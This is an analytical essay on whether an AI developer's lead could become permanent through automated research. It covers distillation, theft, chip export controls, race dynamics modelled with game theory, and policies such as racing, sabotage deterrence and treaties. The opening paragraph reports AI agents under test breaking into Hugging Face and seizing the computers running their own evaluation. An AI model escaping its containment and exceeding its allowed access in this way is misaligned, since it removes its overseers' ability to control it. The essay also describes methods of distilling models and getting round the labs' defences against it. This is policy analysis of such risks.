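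Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs or talk at parties in San Francisco. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and a growing number stay there to work. Kokotajlo expected fewer ideas to spread this way once AIs did the research, but his assumption that a company could easily stop AIs from leaking now looks doubtful. In an incident that Christiano discussed in his lectures, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face and ended up in control of the computers running their own evaluation. The agents were not passing secrets to a competitor, but OpenAI failed to confine them, which a laboratory must be able to do if it hands its research to thousands of agents.

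A fourth channel is distillation, in which a developer puts millions of questions to a stronger model, records the answers and the reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. In February, it had disclosed about 16 million exchanges with Chinese laboratories, about 13 million of them with MiniMax, which concentrated on coding by AI agents. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half of the gap that China's shortage of chips would otherwise cause.

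The leading companies are trying to stop rivals from distilling their models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of questions. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data, and OpenAI says its testers now succeed in extracting hidden reasoning less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. These are the companies' own figures for defences that are still new, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round them. Resellers already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from just a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly after training on the reconstructions.

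Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. When Claude writes code for a customer, most of its actions, such as editing files and running tests, happen on the customer's machine, where the customer can record them. The customer can then run the resulting code to check it, and train another model on whatever works. Hiding the model's reasoning therefore hinders copying less for coding than for other skills. Since AI research is mostly software work, the skill that matters most to the feedback loop is also the easiest for followers to copy.

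Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, offers a rough test of how much copying depends on what the leader exposes. It did well on general benchmarks but trailed the leading American models when the British and American institutes tested its ability to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, while the American models averaged 76 per cent with their safeguards switched off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 largely on Claude's answers, and the US government's science adviser has accused the company of doing so. Anthropic's public models refuse advanced requests to attack software, so such training would have taught Kimi K3 little about it.

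Ordinary delay could explain much of the gap. In April 2026 AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in cyber ability, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and a developer several months behind would not yet have matched them. By October GLM-5.3 had nearly reached GPT-5.5's score on the cyber index, even though GPT-5.5's public version had safeguards too. Followers seem able to work out at least some of what the leader keeps hidden, but more slowly.

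An automated laboratory could close this fourth channel completely only by not selling its best model. ChinaTalk estimates that if drafting gains Chinese companies about six months, and American companies held each model back six months longer, the Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. The real gap could widen even if the measured gap stayed the same. The American companies would give up six months of income from their newest models.

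### Theft and the freedom to stop

Automation would do little to prevent theft, the remaining channel, and would make a theft far more valuable. Theft was central to the argument Christiano made in his interview with Patel in November 2026. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking for himself. He said that developers in a rapid intelligence explosion would quite likely reach a point where they could not control the systems they were producing and would need to slow down. But if a company held back a very powerful system while it worked on safety, he thinks there is a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen, because security at the leading laboratories is not strong enough.

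China could then carry on from where the American company had stopped, so the American company would be under pressure to continue as well, even if it could see its own models going wrong. An unsecured lead can't give a company time to test or repair a system. Christiano therefore wants the laboratories to pause algorithmic progress now, until they can protect their weights and research secrets. In the lectures he argued that they also need better governance and risk management, so that they can stop later, when it matters more.

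The obvious objection to a pause is that it gives away the lead it is meant to protect. In a post on the interview, thezvi replied that there is "way too much worry" about rivals catching up in the ordinary way, even if the top American laboratories paused for a substantial period. But thezvi agreed that theft could be a much bigger problem, because a stolen model would leave the leader in a close race with someone even less able to proceed safely.

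In the baseline of Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. A laboratory with good security could therefore pause for most of a year and still be ahead. If somebody stole its system on the first day of the pause, it would lose its lead that day.

A Chinese laboratory that stole the leading American system would still be short of chips. According to ChinaTalk, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. On Gan's assumptions, the thief would advance at a quarter of the American pace. If the American company kept going for a year, the thief would make only as much progress as the American company makes in three months, and the lead would open up again. If the American company paused for six months, the thief would end up six weeks ahead, and the American company could make that up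 in two months. Theft would therefore hurt a cautious leader more than a reckless one. Six weeks might also matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion, and a government that pooled all its country's chips behind one stolen model would do better than a quarter of the American pace.

This supports Christiano's view that security should come first more than it supports the fear that China will win outright. It also depends on the thief being in China. A rival American company has far more chips, and if it got the same weights or methods, it could keep up from then on.

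The models a company sells would be the hardest to secure. According to thezvi's post, it seems impossible to protect a model's weights from a determined state when the model runs on the cloud services of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, across a large part of the world's AI chips. A model used only inside the company has at least some chance, especially if it helps to guard itself, but even that would be very hard. To be secure, a company would have to confine its best model to a few buildings, and could then sell very little access to it.

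### Chips, money and export controls

The strongest case for a lasting lead is that followers cannot copy chips the way they copy ideas. The Institute for Progress calculates from past trends that 16 times the computing power should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead, before accounting for any distillation. The growth rates in Cunningham and colleagues' paper give nearly the same answer. If training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows about 13.5-fold a year, so a 16-fold advantage amounts to a lead of just under 13 months.

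A factor of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power adds a little over three months to a lead. Distillation, at 6.5 months, therefore helps the Chinese laboratories as much as four times the chips would, a comparison 80,000 Hours also makes. By this rule, a country that gave up half its computing power would lose only about three months, which is one of ChinaTalk's reasons for thinking the United States could slow down and stay ahead. But a lead of 30 months would take about 600 times the rival's computing power.

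The rule assumes that both sides use equally efficient software, so it already assumes a great deal of copying. In Gan's model without copying, a developer with fewer chips falls further behind every month. The record since 2023 looks more like the case with copying, because China's lag has ranged from four to 14 months and recent estimates are close to the average of seven.

Automated research could change that. At present a Chinese laboratory can partly make up for its shortage of chips with talented people, and DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for getting more out of fewer chips. ChinaTalk doubts that this is a general Chinese advantage, since American laboratories can run more experiments and also learn from Chinese ideas. If AIs did the research, chips would determine both how many researchers each side had and how many experiments it could run. A 16-fold advantage in chips would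 become something like a 16-fold advantage in research staff, and a follower that could no longer copy would be in the same position as the follower in Gan's model. This is the best reason to think that a lead could last after the threshold, though none has lasted before it.

An advantage in computing power would help a country more than a company. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can all afford to train models near the top of the index, and Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth on Arena in November. These companies have far more computing power than a newcomer could buy, but the gaps between them are much smaller. One of them might still pull ahead by being first to automate its research, though its competitors would have comparable hardware.

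How long the American advantage in chips lasts depends partly on policy. Only ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China. Since December 2024 American rules have also covered the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of the AI chips it makes this year. As a result, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. By the rule above, a 50-fold advantage would be worth about 18 months, so Chinese companies may have cut roughly five months from the lag by obtaining foreign chips. This estimate is imprecise because it compares production with what laboratories actually use.

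Chinese companies get chips for AI in several ways. This year they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are designed for gaming and design work and fall just under the export limits. Smugglers have relabelled top AI chips under an invented brand, and one network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth. Most of all, Chinese companies rent, because American rules do not stop them from using Nvidia's best chips in data centres abroad. Tencent rents from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending the training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it.

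Enforcement can work. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. But support for the controls is uneven within the United States. In January the US government approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, and Nvidia's chief executive wants to sell China more. China's government told its AI companies to hold off buying, to protect its own chip industry. A lead that rests on export controls would last only as long as successive governments kept them in place.

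Revenue also favours the leaders. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because they give most of their best models away. The American companies can spend the difference on more chips, the kind of feedback Sytsma's model describes. But investors can make up part of a follower's shortfall. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but according to CAISI its market value rose about tenfold, to $65 billion, in the six months after it listed in January 2026.

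The leaders' income also depends on staying in front. AISI estimated that one long cyberattack test cost about $85 to run on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less. A company that kept its newest system secret to protect its lead would have to pay for its chips by selling older systems, and customers could soon get similar ones elsewhere for much less.

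## What people conclude from the promise of a permanent lead

Nobody yet knows whether a lead could last once AI does its own research, but governments and companies have to act before they find out. People who take the possibility seriously have proposed four conflicting policies. Some want their country to race for a permanent lead. Others want states to threaten any rival that comes close to one. A third group wants everyone to agree not to try, and a fourth wants to avoid committing to any of these plans while so much is uncertain.

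The forecast does not imply any policy by itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that the case for racing also assumes that a country's security depends heavily on who gains the decisive advantage, and that some other country is racing or soon will be. They add that the case depends on the advantage being decisive. If it were not, losing would be much less frightening, because the winner could not dominate the other nations, and they might catch up in time.

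### Racing for the prize

Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), which includes *The Free World Must Prevail*, makes the best-known case for racing. He wrote that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind".

Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a technological lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expected a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be just as decisive, because AI could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. But at ten times the normal pace, a one-year lead equals only ten years of normal progress, and matching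 the coalition's lead would take two to three years. He thought a lead of months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion, but that would require progress much faster than ten times the normal pace. The comparison is also limited because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

He valued a lead partly as time to be careful. He thought a country two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were safe, while a country two months ahead would have no margin and would almost certainly press on. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he wanted it to offer China a deal. China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI, and the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI.

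He called the hope for an earlier safety treaty "fanciful" because of the history of arms control. The agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. Disarmament to very low levels is less stable, because a small secret programme could overwhelm everyone else. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, an agreement to stop just short of superintelligence would have the same weakness.

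The argument about caution is the strongest part of Aschenbrenner's case, but it depends on a larger lead than the United States has, since Chinese models have recently been only about seven months behind. He thought China could close the gap by building power stations faster and stealing the laboratories' methods, some of which he said a person could explain in a one-hour call. He therefore wanted the laboratories to improve their security at once.

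Within months, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar policy. In November 2024 it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). The U.S. government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title.

Supporters of racing also answer the charge that they neglect safety by arguing that slowing down the best systems might slow down safety research, since safety researchers need powerful AI to study and may need its help. That is a good argument against stopping too early, but it gives no reason to expect developers to spend the time they gain on safety.

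### What the prize does to caution

A simple example shows how a permanent lead affects that choice. Two equally matched developers can each be careful or rush. Success is worth 100 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If only one rushes, its chance of winning rises to 75 per cent, but its system then has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

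If second place is worth nothing, being careful is worth 47.5 on average and rushing is worth 60. If the loser will soon catch up, so that second place is worth 90, being careful is worth about 90 and rushing about 81. Rushing is the better choice when second place is worth less than about 53, and being careful is better when it is worth more. The technology is equally dangerous in both cases, which differ only in the value of second place.

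*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a general model of this choice. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is called "enmity". When *e* is 0, a team does not mind whose AI succeeds, and when *e* is 1, another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

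When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and each such win gains it *se*. It also adds a risk *ε* to the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. Greater enmity (*e*) and more teams (*n*) reduce safety (*s*). A larger *μ* increases it, because skill then matters more than haste.

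The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with *μ* set to 1. At that value, a team with no skill that takes no precautions can tie with the most skilled team if that team takes every precaution.

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 per cent | 50 per cent | 60 per cent | 80 per cent |
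| Their own capability | 56 per cent | 67 per cent | 72 per cent | 83 per cent |
| Everyone's capability | 42 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent | 83 per cent |

Armstrong and colleagues say that trust, shared technology or joint projects could reduce enmity (*e*) between teams. Believing that the winner will rule for good raises *e* just as hatred does, even between teams that have no quarrel with each other. Lower enmity always reduces the risk in their model, so everyone should be safer if the teams believe that any lead will be brief.

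The model also partly supports Aschenbrenner. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A leader that is 0.2 ahead takes only a fifth of the possible precautions if *e* is 1, but four-fifths if *e* is 0.25. A longer lead therefore makes the leader more cautious, but fear of a permanent defeat raises *e*, so the same level of caution requires a longer lead. The exact fractions mean little, because the model assumes that a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster.

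Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked how the choice between safe and unsafe development depends on how soon a developer can reach "AI supremacy". In their model a race lasts *W* rounds. In each round the developers share a market payment *b* in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish also wins a prize *B*. Safe developers pay a cost *c* every round. Unsafe ones avoid the cost and work *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. In any round they may also be caught and earn nothing. Virtual developers play one another and tend to copy whoever does better.

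When the prize is near, it matters far more than the income from each round. Two unsafe developers reach it *s* times as fast as two safe ones but lose everything with probability *p*, so both do better by being safe if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. An unsafe developer can also beat a safe rival and take the whole prize instead of half, so safe behaviour spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). When *s* is 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, unsafe developers take over even though everyone would be better off if all were safe.

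When the prize is far away, safe developers usually prevail, because they can live on the income from each round.

Han and colleagues varied the length of the race, but a larger prize has the same effect as a shorter race, because their payoffs for safe and unsafe developers depend on the prize divided by the number of rounds. In one of their examples, the race has 100 rounds, the market pays 4 a round, safety costs 1, and the authorities catch unsafe work half the time. With a prize of 10,000 and a setback risk of 60 per cent, unsafe developers take over. If I cut the prize to 100 and change nothing else, the same formulas favour safe developers. The switch comes at about 430, close to the 400 that the market pays over the whole race. A lead of a few months might be worth that much or less, but a permanent one would be worth far more.

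The model also gives a reason not to regulate every race in the same way. If the risk of a setback is low, everyone in the model is better off when developers move fast, and rules that slow them down only delay the benefits. The result for a near prize still holds when all the racers share the damage, and the dangerous middle zone grows as more racers join.

### Sabotage and the reasons to strike early

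A country that is losing the race can also attack the leader. Suppose a follower values its present position at 100 and being permanently dominated at 0, and believes that a limited attack on the leader's data centres has an even chance of preserving its position. If a failed attack would leave it as badly off as permanent domination, attacking is worth 50 on average. Waiting is worth 80 if the leader's advantage will be brief and 0 if it will be permanent. The follower therefore attacks if it thinks the chance of a permanent lead is above 37.5 per cent.

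Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing gives rivals a motive to attack the leader. A rival would have to attack before the leader finished, and it might hope to contain the resulting war by using hacking or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leader might avoid war and find a problem with each. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then it would not be racing, and the leader would have no reason to race either. The leader might hide its progress, but a project that needs so many chips and researchers and so much electricity is hard to hide. Finally, the rival might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to be careful.

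Aschenbrenner's plan has a serious problem, because a lead long enough to allow caution is also the kind most likely to provoke an attack. He saw part of this problem. In a footnote to his essay, he describes a limited period before someone pulls away irreversibly, when every country would have a strong incentive to disable its enemies' computing clusters. The deal he wanted to offer China was partly meant to prevent a last-ditch attack, but it would come only once China knew it had lost, when the incentive to attack would be strongest.

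A rival that can steal the leader's research can keep pace without fighting, but if the leader's security is good enough to prevent theft, attack becomes the rival's main remaining option. Gathering a project in one well-guarded place also makes it easier to destroy in a single strike.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No state would make an aggressive bid for a strategic monopoly, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project by secretly degrading its training runs or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals have reason to act whether the leading state keeps control of its AI or loses it, because both outcomes threaten the rivals' survival. They therefore conclude, contrary to Aschenbrenner, that a strategic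 monopoly is so valuable that other states will never let anyone gain one.

They think that states are already close to this situation and that some care could make it stable. Governments would agree in advance which steps would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them. In a TIME essay, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they ask American readers to imagine that Beijing is ahead and about to reach recursive self-improvement, and to consider how the United States might reasonably respond.

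The precedents cited for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) are less reassuring. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, and the Soviet Union and China both got nuclear weapons. In both cases the stronger side would have been attacking a weaker one that was catching up, whereas MAIM requires the weaker side to be willing to attack the stronger one and risk retaliation.

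*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes MAIM as a "hyperactive" form of mutual assured destruction, with a constant danger of pre-emptive attack. Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an act that everybody would notice, whereas MAIM requires a state to judge from outside when a rival's project has become intolerable. If progress is continuous, there is no obvious moment when this happens, and if AI research speeds up through better software on existing chips, spies may see little change. A state may act too late if it waits for clear proof, or start a war over an ordinary commercial model if it acts on weak evidence.

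MAIM depends on belief in a decisive lead as much as racing does. A government that expected to catch up within seven months would have little reason to bomb a rival's AI facilities.

CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, advises the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to copy or steal the technology if China develops it first. The second recommendation makes sense only if a follower could still catch up.

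### Agreeing not to race

For the sake of argument, Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' main assumptions, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. They conclude that a race would then defeat its own purpose. A country that avoided war would still have to keep control of the system and stop the few people in charge of it from taking power at home.

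Their most original point is about speed. To be decisive, the first superintelligence must beat every other advanced AI at the time, as well as every army. That is likely only if capability improves extremely fast near the end, which is also when the AI would be hardest to control. They doubt that a leader could pull away gradually, because rivals would see it happening and the technology would spread. Kokotajlo and Sytsma, whose arguments for a gradual route appeared earlier, disagree. If they are right, a country might gain a decisive lead slowly enough to keep control of its AI, which would weaken this part of the case against racing.

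The two sides also disagree about which game describes the race between states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to hold back too. The table compares their illustrative payoffs. Only the order of the numbers within each column matters.

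| What the two countries do | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 10 each |
| One races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

The games differ in what a country gains by racing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is a country's best outcome, as it would be if the winner gained a permanent lead and kept control of its AI. In the trust dilemma, it is only slightly better than both countries racing, because the lone racer still risks a catastrophe. If we take the trust dilemma's payoffs literally, a country should hold back when it sees more than about an 11 per cent chance that the other will too. If racing alone had a payoff of 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to be above 50 per cent. If the payoff were more than 10, even certainty that the other would hold back would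 not be enough.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing looks rational. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it refrains, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control (Armstrong and colleagues' *e* is 1). It therefore builds. Suppose instead that China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and would otherwise gain an advantage that was bad for the United States but less bad than a catastrophe. Building is then the smaller risk only if China's victory would be more than 44 per cent as bad as losing control. A permanent Chinese dictatorship over the world might be that bad, but a Chinese lead of a year or so probably would not be.

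The example also treats China's choice as fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, so the 20 per cent would rise if the United States started a crash programme. Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, says in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that a Manhattan-style project might spur China to race, but a moratorium might let China or another country get ahead.

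An agreement would therefore depend on verification. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI because it would be large, distinctive and separate from the rest of the economy. That was easier to believe in 2024 than in 2026, when companies were using the same kinds of models and chips to automate their AI research and to serve customers. Inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were, so there is more reason for Aschenbrenner's worry about a secret breakout.

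The model by Han and colleagues partly supports both sides. It includes developers that start out safe and then copy their opponent's previous move. When the prize is near, adding them does not change the conditions under which safe behaviour wins, so a promise to retaliate is not enough. But if the risk of a setback is high enough, developers choose safety without any agreement. A treaty would matter most at intermediate levels of risk, where it would have to be enforceable.

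### Keeping the options open

RAND researchers have proposed that the United States avoid committing itself to one strategy for superintelligence. In *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026), Matt Chessen describes seven possible strategies and argues that each rests on unsettled assumptions. A country that commits to one too early or too late loses the chance to choose another.

*Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises the seven strategies in the RAND report behind the presentation. Three are ways to live with superintelligence. The United States could lead and suppress everyone else, develop the technology jointly with a group that includes China, or prepare society through voluntary commitments and testing. Three more aim to prevent superintelligence or survive it. They are a verified worldwide halt, a halt at home combined with force against foreign programmes, and, if all else fails, protected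 settlements where some people could keep control of their lives. The last strategy is to accelerate and rely on competition to make AI safe. RAND's version of deterrence differs from MAIM because the United States would stop its own most advanced work first.

RAND lists five open questions, one of which is whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. If such an advantage is achievable and the United States could keep it, acting alone might be sensible. If technology spreads too easily, no country could use AI to dictate terms to the rest. The other four are how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to hold back, and whether one country can suppress another's programme.

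Much of what RAND wants to fund in the meantime would be useful under any of the other three policies. It wants the government to see what advanced AI can do and where the computing power is, at home and abroad, and to build tools that could verify an agreement. A state that races needs that information to know how long its lead is, and a state that relies on sabotage needs it to choose when to act. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know one another's capabilities take more risks than teams that know nothing. Those teams cannot make agreements or punish anyone, so they can use the information only to judge how close the race is. Governments that improve monitoring before they have an agreement to enforce might also take more risks.

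The main difficulty with RAND's strategy is time. Waiting is worthwhile only if the important facts become clear before the government has to decide, and in an eight-month takeoff they might not. New agencies and monitoring systems take years to build, so a government that wants to keep its options open has to spend heavily now on plans it may never use.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, propose reducing the advantage of being first instead of trying to win the race or slow it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. A country that could withstand whatever a more advanced rival did would lose less by coming second, so it would have less reason to cut corners or attack. This seems the most useful of RAND's proposals,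 because it helps whether or not a permanent lead is possible. It would fail if the leader's advantage were as large as Aschenbrenner expects, and nobody can test the defences against weapons that do not exist yet.

### Do warnings recruit racers?

Frelinger and Mueller think the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage is what drives an all-out race. In the RAND podcast interview *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger said that countries become unpredictable when they act on expectations about the future, and he spoke of "self-induced fears". If they are right, people who warn about an intelligence explosion may be encouraging the race they want to prevent, because any warning that the first self-improving AI could rule the world also describes a prize for building it.

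Han and colleagues suggested in 2019 that rhetoric about how close AGI is might strongly influence the race, though they left this out of their model. Their results show how this could happen. Developers who believe the prize is near have the incentives of a short race even if the prize is decades away, so a wrong forecast can lead them to cut corners.

A public warning to one government also reaches its rivals. Aschenbrenner wanted to wake up the American government, and he expected advances in AI to wake up China's. Katzke and Futerman point out that American advocates have given China and Russia clear reasons to worry about their security. Amodei, for example, hoped that a coalition of democracies could turn military superiority into an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official who doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion could still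 be alarmed that influential Americans expect one.

The evidence is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, was reportedly influential in American policy circles. The Commission called for a Manhattan-style project that November, and the Action Plan followed in July 2025. But Katzke and Futerman wrote in December 2024 that the call had not yet had much effect on military or industrial policy, and that most American politicians wanted a general technological advantage over China rather than a race to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought talk of a race had spread but a race to AGI had not begun.

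Government decisions in 2026 also fit poorly with a firm belief in a permanent lead. The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and China told its companies to hold off buying. Both decisions look like ordinary industrial policy, and neither government would likely have made its decision if it had expected the winner to rule the world.

Companies can use the promise to raise money, as in Anthropic's pitch to investors. But they would compete hard even if nobody believed in a permanent lead, because being first is profitable while it lasts. Their haste is therefore weak evidence that they believe the promise.

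Some people close to the leading laboratories have asked for more caution, including Christiano, who proposed a pause. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that American strategy was mostly the one RAND calls acceleration. He compared it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. Both men expect very rapid progress, so believing in a fast takeoff does not always lead people to favor racing.

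War games give more direct evidence about the fear of coming second. Katzke and Futerman cite one by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which countries that were behind regularly attacked. The designers' explanation was that a country might see a rival's use of such powerful AI as a threat to its existence if no treaty guaranteed its independence. A permanent lead would create the same motive, which suggests that guarantees to the losers could matter as much as limits on the winner. But players in a game face no real danger when they attack, so they probably attack more readily than governments would.

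*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which a simulated national security adviser leads participants through an AI crisis. To test how much the promise of a permanent lead changes people's decisions, the organisers could give the same crisis to two groups of officials, telling one that followers would probably catch up within a year and the other that they never would. If the second group accepted more safety risks or chose sabotage more often, the difference would measure the promise's effect.
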